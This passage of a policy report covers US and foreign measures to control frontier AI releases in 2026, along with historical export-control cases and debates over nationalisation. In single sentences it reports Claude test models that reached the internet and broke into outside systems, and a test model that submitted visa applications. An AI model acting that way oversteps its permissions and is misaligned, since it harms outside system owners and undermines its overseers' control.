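- how little work an attacker needs to do to use it
- how easily someone could find it

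The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first, since other models could do the same work. A scale like this would give officials a stated reason to act or not to act. But developers would be designing the standard that the government might use to block their products.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models. It wanted Congress to create that power, with a transparent process and decisions based on technical facts.

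### Whether export law covers the use of a model

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a Commerce Department regulation that lets officials notify a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, is fast because officials do not have to write a general rule first.

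Mayer Brown found several parts of the order legally new. The first was that Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The law defines controlled "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter identified no such item.

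The order also treated using a model as an export, although Fable 5's weights stay on the server when it answers a user's question. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if it involved no transfer of technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

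The order's third novelty was its geographical scope. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order required a licence for every foreigner in the world, whatever they wanted to do with the model. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

Two House Democrats and two House Republicans raised similar points with Lutnick in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when to restore access.

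Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Officials withdrew the order before the end of the month, which lifted the restriction the company was challenging. The department's broad reading of its powers therefore remains open to challenge, and officials could try to use it again.

### How the controls ended

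Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for certain American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place. For a few days the government in effect chose which organisations could use Mythos 5.

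On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. On X, Lutnick gave a vaguer explanation, writing that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

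In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, fix them and cooperate with the government, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described. The company published more detailed commitments of its own:

- **Early access:** Before a broad release, designated officials can test any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards.
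- **Warnings:** Anthropic will tell the government promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- **Resources:** It will provide staff and computing power for the government's testing and research.
- **Standards:** It will work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time, but it stops more of ordinary users' harmless programming requests.

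Anthropic was already doing some of what it promised. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But it made the promises while the government was keeping its best product off the market. Early access became part of a settlement for Anthropic, although the executive order had described it as voluntary.

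### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an export order. On 26 June, the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5, it announced that it had shown officials what its new GPT-5.6 models could do. At the government's request, it would first release them only to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected to release the models more widely within weeks. Meanwhile, it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

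The procedure resembled the one in the executive order, but it began while the agencies were still designing that framework. OpenAI was free to refuse, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models for two weeks, and OpenAI had reason to want a say in the rules for future releases. The public record does not show which mattered more. Satellite companies had faced a similar choice that spring, when Planet withheld images of the Middle East at the government's request.

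### The White House accord of 29 September

Over the summer, developers disclosed incidents in which their models had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also reported testing incidents.

The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

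1. The company monitors a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether the model gets into systems it should not.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

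The accord is broader than the June order, which covers only cybersecurity and applies only once a model is nearly ready for its first outside users. The accord also applies during training, so in principle it covers a model that a company uses internally and never releases. But it gives the government no part in the testing and no power to stop a release. Under all four layers, the company's managers and directors decide whether to release a model.

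Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks thought it showed the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

### The Super Intelligence Force

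On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its contract dispute with Anthropic. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

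The task force's leaders first acted after a State Department spokesman disclosed that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted visa applications. The task force told all AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they created no new penalties.

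The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn officials of breaches and bypasses. The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that new laws or rules were not discussed at the meeting.

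On 3 December, the six companies and the task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

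The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards for the audits. This could be useful if the auditors help write demanding standards, but it could also leave each auditor checking a company against rules the company wrote for itself. The published commitments do not require a company to wait for an audit before releasing a model, or to withdraw a model that fails one.

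### How much a release depends on approval

American developers do not need approval to release a model, but the events of June gave them good reason to find out beforehand what officials think. The government stopped one company by invoking export law and restricted another with a request. A developer planning a launch now has to consider that it could receive a similar letter at any time, even after customers have started using the model.

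This arrangement lacks the main features of a licensing system, such as an application process, a published standard and a deadline for officials to respond. Consulting the government before a launch does not necessarily protect a developer from controls. Anthropic let officials test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but they still imposed the controls three days after it.

The evidence for informal approval comes from two companies in a single month, both with models that were unusually strong at cybersecurity. This is too little evidence to conclude that every important release now needs the administration's consent. A developer whose model does not alarm officials can still release it when it likes. The government has the most influence over a company that sells access to a powerful model on its own servers. It has much less once a company has published a model's weights for anyone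 to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

The informal approach lets officials respond in days to a danger that no rule anticipated, and it spares small developers the paperwork. But it also lets an administration treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon when the export letter arrived. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced Lutnick, but without published criteria Anthropic could not easily show that it was being treated like everyone else.

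### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the informal system with a law that says who tests a model, who can block it and on what grounds. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and supply information on request, including a system's code and weights. A company that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill makes taking part a condition of release, but does not require a model to pass the tests. The department would recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing.

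Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An independent judge could therefore examine the evidence before a developer faced an indefinite ban, a protection Anthropic lacked in June. But a catastrophic risk can be real without being imminent, and officials might struggle to prove that a model was dangerous if few outsiders had tested it.

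Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Since January 2026, for example, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

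The table compares these proposals with the American measures of 2026 and the European Union's AI Act.

| Measure | Who tests | Who can block a release | On what grounds | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, on cyber abilities | Nobody | None | Up to 30 days before the first trusted partners get access |
| Export order, June 2026 | No set tester | Commerce Department | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | At any time |
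| White House accord, September 2026 | The company and an outside auditor | The company | Its own standards | During training and after release |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy programme | The government, by enforcing the duty to take part | Failure to comply | Before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the government brings a case |
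| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | European Commission | Breach of the Act or serious systemic risk | Mainly after release |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the European Union can require

The EU regulates AI models sold in Europe, even if the developer is based elsewhere. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that level. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

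Developers can release models in the EU without prior approval. They do the first tests themselves, and those that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send the European Commission a report on each model's risks around the time they release it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules by demanding documents, testing models itself or appointing experts to do so, and requiring developers to restrict, withdraw or recall models. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

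The Commission's power to order a recall resembles what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic, but it is subject to more procedure. The law lists the developer's duties in advance, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The process is slower, however, because the Commission normally has to gather evidence and hear from the company before it acts.

### China's draft export controls

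China proposed its own export controls on AI in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

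The Chinese draft and the American order differ most over remote use. China would not count access through a website, an app or a programming interface as an export, whereas Lutnick's letter stopped that kind of access. A foreigner could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model that runs on servers in China, but the company might need a licence to install the same model in a data centre in Singapore. The draft is meant to keep the technology itself in China, while the American order was meant to prevent foreigners from using a model's capabilities.

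China also published its list as a proposal before enforcing it, and the categories apply to every company. The American letter named one company's products and took effect the evening it arrived.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which foreigners can run on their own computers. Requiring even a simple licence for new releases would give Beijing a way to delay or refuse them later, but would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

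China controls the domestic release of AI models more tightly than the United States or the EU. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so a model can pass without anyone determining whether it could help with a cyberattack.

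## Which controls held, and whether the reasons apply to AI

The table compares thirteen cases. In twelve of them, private people or companies held at least part of the technology. The exception is the material for nuclear weapons, which governments controlled from the start. The table includes it because people often propose it as a model for AI. "Adversaries" means whoever officials wanted to keep the technology from, which for radio was Britain.

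| Technology | Who held it | Tool | In force | Were adversaries denied it? | What ended or replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | American Marconi and other firms | Wartime takeover | 1917–20 | Ownership yes, the technology no | RCA, then federal licences |
| Fission research | University physicists | Agreed withholding | From 1940 | Partly | Secrecy inside the bomb project |
| Private inventions | Inventors and firms | Secrecy orders | Since 1951 | Unknown | Still in force |
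| Nuclear weapons material | Governments | Inspections, treaties, export limits | Since 1957 | Mostly | Still in force |
| Integrated circuits | Chip makers | Military purchasing | 1960s | Not the aim | Civilian demand |
| Recombinant DNA | Universities, then companies too | Grant conditions | Since 1976 | Not the aim | Looser rules from the end of 1978 |
| Cryptography papers | University researchers | Voluntary review | 1980s | Probably not | Faded as the field grew |
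| Civilian GPS | The government, with private users | Degraded signal | 1990–2000 | Hardly | Regional jamming and M-code |
| Fast computers | Computer makers | Export thresholds in MTOPS | 1992–2006 | For a time | A measure that ignored ordinary clusters |
| Satellite images | Imaging companies | Operating licences | Since 1992 | Sometimes | Still in force, but looser since 2020 |
| Encryption software | Companies and programmers | Export licences | Until 2000 | Casual users yes, determined ones no | A single technical review |
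| Communications satellites | Satellite makers | Munitions licences | 1999–2014 | American help yes, better rockets no | Dual-use licences, with a ban on China |
| H5N1 flu papers | Two university teams | Agreed withholding | 2011–12 | No | Full publication |

### Five explanations of success

Five conditions might explain why some controls worked: a physical chokepoint, few suppliers, little foreign availability, the state as main customer, and a better control ready to replace the old one. Each explanation fits one case but is contradicted by another.

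Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for a physical chokepoint. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to make, so inspectors have something to count. Vermeer notes that dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten ever have, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. GPS fits this pattern worst, because the US government owned every satellite but sent everyone a signal that civilians could correct.

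Having few suppliers helped most in October 2001, when only one company could sell high-resolution satellite images of Afghanistan and the Pentagon bought them all. But the 1939 plan to withhold fission research from publication also involved very few laboratories, and it failed because one refused to take part.

Encryption is the clearest example of foreign availability undermining a control. Foreign companies sold the same ciphers, so a rule that bound only Americans could not keep them from a determined buyer. Drones fit less well, because the refusal to sell helped create the foreign supplier. James Lewis writes for CEPA that the United States turned down Turkey's requests for American drones, and Turkey then built its own industry and became a strong competitor. A count of foreign suppliers at the time of the refusal would not have included Turkey. Lewis also recognises a few successes,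 such as controls on the designs of military jet engine parts, which covered the know-how for making them.

In 1962 the military bought every integrated circuit that American firms made, so it could set the terms. Purchasing power does not easily explain why many biotechnology companies followed the National Institutes of Health's rules, since the government bought little from them.

Selective Availability, the deliberate error added to civilian GPS signals, is the best example of a control that ended when a better one was ready. By the time the errors stopped, the Pentagon could jam GPS regionally. Navy control of radio also had a successor ready, RCA, but the Navy had no binding say over the company, which soon used its patents against rival manufacturers.

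### Limits of the comparison

With thirteen cases and five explanations, some matches will be luck. The cases also influenced one another. The US government relaxed its controls on encryption, computers and GPS between 1996 and 2002, after the Cold War and while the electronics and software industries were growing fast. A change in political priorities could explain much of all three decisions. The government tightened controls on communications satellites in 1999, but only after a scandal over China.

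Nearly all the cases are American, so they reflect a country where inventors can sue, newspapers can publish leaks and Congress can refuse to pass a bill. A government facing less resistance might have kept some of these controls longer. Successful secrecy is also missing from the record, for the same reasons that secrecy orders are so hard to judge.

It is also hard to tell whether a control failed or achieved a useful delay. Vermeer counts a governance failure only when someone breaches the controls and the outcome is broadly considered bad. By that definition, Selective Availability did not clearly fail, because no obvious harm followed. It looks much worse if judged by whether it denied an enemy anything. To settle this, a historian would need to know what hostile countries would have built with an accurate GPS signal.

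### Who owns the computing power

Frontier AI has a stronger physical chokepoint than encryption did. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American, so Washington could in principle reach most of the supply through them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from firms like these.

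However, the leading AI developers use only part of that capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the world's working stock at the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3, a capable model, on about 2,000 chips, or roughly one eight-thousandth of that stock. Today's best models need far more, but a government that wanted to stop anyone from training a model as capable as V3 would have to monitor a great many data centres.

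The concentration may increase. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two companies started with a fifth of the world's capacity and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about two-fifths of it in two and a half years. Officials would then have fewer companies to deal with at the frontier.

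Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Controlling large data centres can therefore delay the spread of an ability, but can do little once a small model has it.

### How long a lead lasts

For AI, foreign availability depends largely on how many months foreign models lag behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies outside the US government's control. Epoch AI has measured how far these models trail the best closed ones, as has the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* provides a third estimate by comparing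 scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
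| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag measured on private benchmarks may be more realistic, because developers can tune a model to public questions. Even so, every estimate is under a year. A control on the newest closed models can limit access to their abilities for a few months, but last year's abilities are already available to anyone.

Those older abilities are still dangerous. AISI had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older, for a little over half the price. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

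AISI warns against assuming that the lag will stay this short. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen, and its results do not predict how soon open models will match them.

Weights can also spread without the developer's consent, because they are just a large file. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies were circulating publicly within about a week. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. A developer can block suspicious accounts, but it cannot hide the answers from paying customers.

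### Company servers and government money

Access through a company's servers is the best chokepoint for closed models. A developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and withdraw a model, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. These firms can still get around a refusal by using false accounts or another company's model, but PGP users in the 1990s had no refusal to get around.

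Developers lose these powers when they publish a model's weights. Yet according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary review reportedly does not cover open-source models. A review limited to closed models leaves out the only ones that officials could not withdraw later.

Government purchasing gives the state much less influence over AI companies than it gave over early chipmakers. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Anthropic saw hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from its Pentagon work alone. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion. At that rate, even $500 million would be only about 1.5 per cent of a year's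 revenue. The government has more influence through things the companies need, such as building permits, electricity and access to foreign markets.

No better control is ready yet. AISI thinks a combination of measures could reduce the risks of open-weight models, but that no current approach guarantees safety. It treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to fix their systems, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar tools. Defenders have a few months each time, whereas the Pentagon had a decade to replace Selective Availability.

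### Matching the control to the technology

People who study this history disagree about what governments should do with AI. Vermeer, in a report for the research organisation RAND, argues that the right model depends on the technology's characteristics:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
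| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries describe early periods. The internet's security risks became obvious only later, for example, and the genetics column reflects the mid-1970s. Vermeer then sets out three possible futures for AI:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, governments could borrow from nuclear controls, perhaps with an international agency.
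- If it poses little risk, they could fund useful research and leave most rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, they should avoid repeating the encryption controls. Agreements among researchers, companies and public bodies, like those on genetic engineering, may work better.

All three depend on some agreement about the risks. In Vermeer's account, biologists accepted a pause on certain experiments in the 1970s because they were a small community that shared specific safety concerns. A 2023 proposal to pause AI research had no such consensus behind it, and many of its own signatories ignored it.

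The main difficulty is that frontier AI fits two of these futures at once. Training the best model is expensive and needs scarce chips, but a few months later an open-weight model may offer similar abilities to anyone. Nuclear-style controls might suit the best model while it is being trained but be useless for the open-weight models that later match it. Vermeer allows that different kinds of AI may need different rules, but such rules would work only if governments can keep the kinds separate.

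### Targeted denial

The targeted denial that Porteous and Kaplan recommend assumes that broad limits become less effective as engineers find ways around them, and that a provider can identify dangerous customers. They offer it as a longer-lasting alternative to the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

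Targeted denial suits closed models well because the provider sees every request, but a person whom every American company refuses can still download GLM-5.3. Targeted denial is also aimed at misuse by customers, while the employees were worried about the pace of development. Checking customers' identities would not slow a company that was using its own model to build the next one.

### Gradual or full nationalisation

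In "soft nationalisation", the state gains more and more say over a company without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, expects the US government to take this route in stages:

1. Officials gain visibility through tests, incident reports and information about large computing clusters.
2. They attach conditions to some releases and decide who may use the riskiest abilities.
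3. They bring developers into classified work, with secure facilities and priority access to chips and power.
4. They take over a company only if the earlier stages fail or a crisis occurs.

This could happen faster if a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learn about a major advance too late, the military comes to depend on private models, or China makes a breakthrough. The argument depends on two assumptions, that officials will keep wanting more control as models improve and that buying the companies outright would be too slow and legally difficult. The Cairo Review argues that China has even less need for formal ownership, because it can already steer private companies through licences, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power.

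The events of June 2026 support this forecast, but it is hard to prove wrong, since almost any new rule could count as another step towards nationalisation. As a policy, the idea is riskier, because each improvised intervention gives foreign customers a reason to choose a model that Washington cannot switch off. The Cairo Review itself warns that this could speed up adoption of Chinese open-weight models.

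Others expect the state to go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually run a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that such a system would determine military power, that private companies cannot protect it from foreign spies, and that it needs a public chain of command. If all three premises are right, it is hard to defend leaving the technology to company executives.

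A government takeover could damage the AI labs it was meant to secure. Researchers might leave, and the government would have to separate the labs from the rest of companies such as Google. A takeover would also give whoever ran the government an extraordinary amount of power. Senator Bernie Sanders has instead proposed a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies, according to R Street. That would give the public part of the profits but would not by itself protect a model's weights from spies.

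Past cases are a rough starting point for judging how likely full control is. In an exploratory count of important technologies invented between 1880 and 2023, the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 cases, or 28 per cent, with shared projects counted as fractions. Control here means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The share was 38 per cent for the most expensive technologies and 24 per cent for the others. It was 35 per cent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 per cent at other times.

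These differences are fragile. The expensive group had only eight technologies, and three of them were under government control. Reclassifying one of those three as uncontrolled would cut the share from 38 per cent to 25 and almost remove the gap. The count also leaves out important inventions such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

A bigger problem is that the count measures who was in charge when a technology first worked. Private companies already lead in AI, so the more relevant question is how often a government takes over technology that others developed. Among the thirteen cases in the first table, the only outright takeover was of radio. It happened in wartime, under a law that Congress had already passed, and lasted less than three years.

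### The case against state control

R Street opposes both gradual and full nationalisation. It argues that competition leads to better products than officials can plan, and that regulators come to protect the companies they depend on. It mainly cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed in the 1970s to run the board that set American airline fares and routes. Kahn concluded that the board was so protective of existing airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it. R Street also fears that a government with shares in AI companies would influence what their models tell people.

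Sudden orders may discourage companies even when they stay privately owned. After the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such orders have a "chilling effect" on research, because the next order could cost a developer billions in revenue.

CEPA cites machine tools as an earlier example of the damage. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used imported tools to make quieter submarine propellers, and the United States tightened its export controls. Lewis says the tighter controls drove American toolmakers out of business. Japanese competition was also hurting them, so the controls were probably only partly to blame.

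The record of state involvement is more mixed than R Street suggests. Military orders helped make integrated circuits cheap, and the government paid for much of the internet's early development. But Vermeer credits the internet's success partly to officials who left design decisions to others and then privatised the network. That supports R Street's case against state management, though not against public funding.

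R Street's examples also concern a different kind of harm. Protected airlines and telephone companies mostly harmed their own customers, through high prices and poor service. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model harms people who never bought the model, and competition gives developers little reason to pay for preventing it. R Street accepts that generally applicable regulation can address some AI concerns, so its disagreement with supporters of tighter oversight is partly about which rules count as control.
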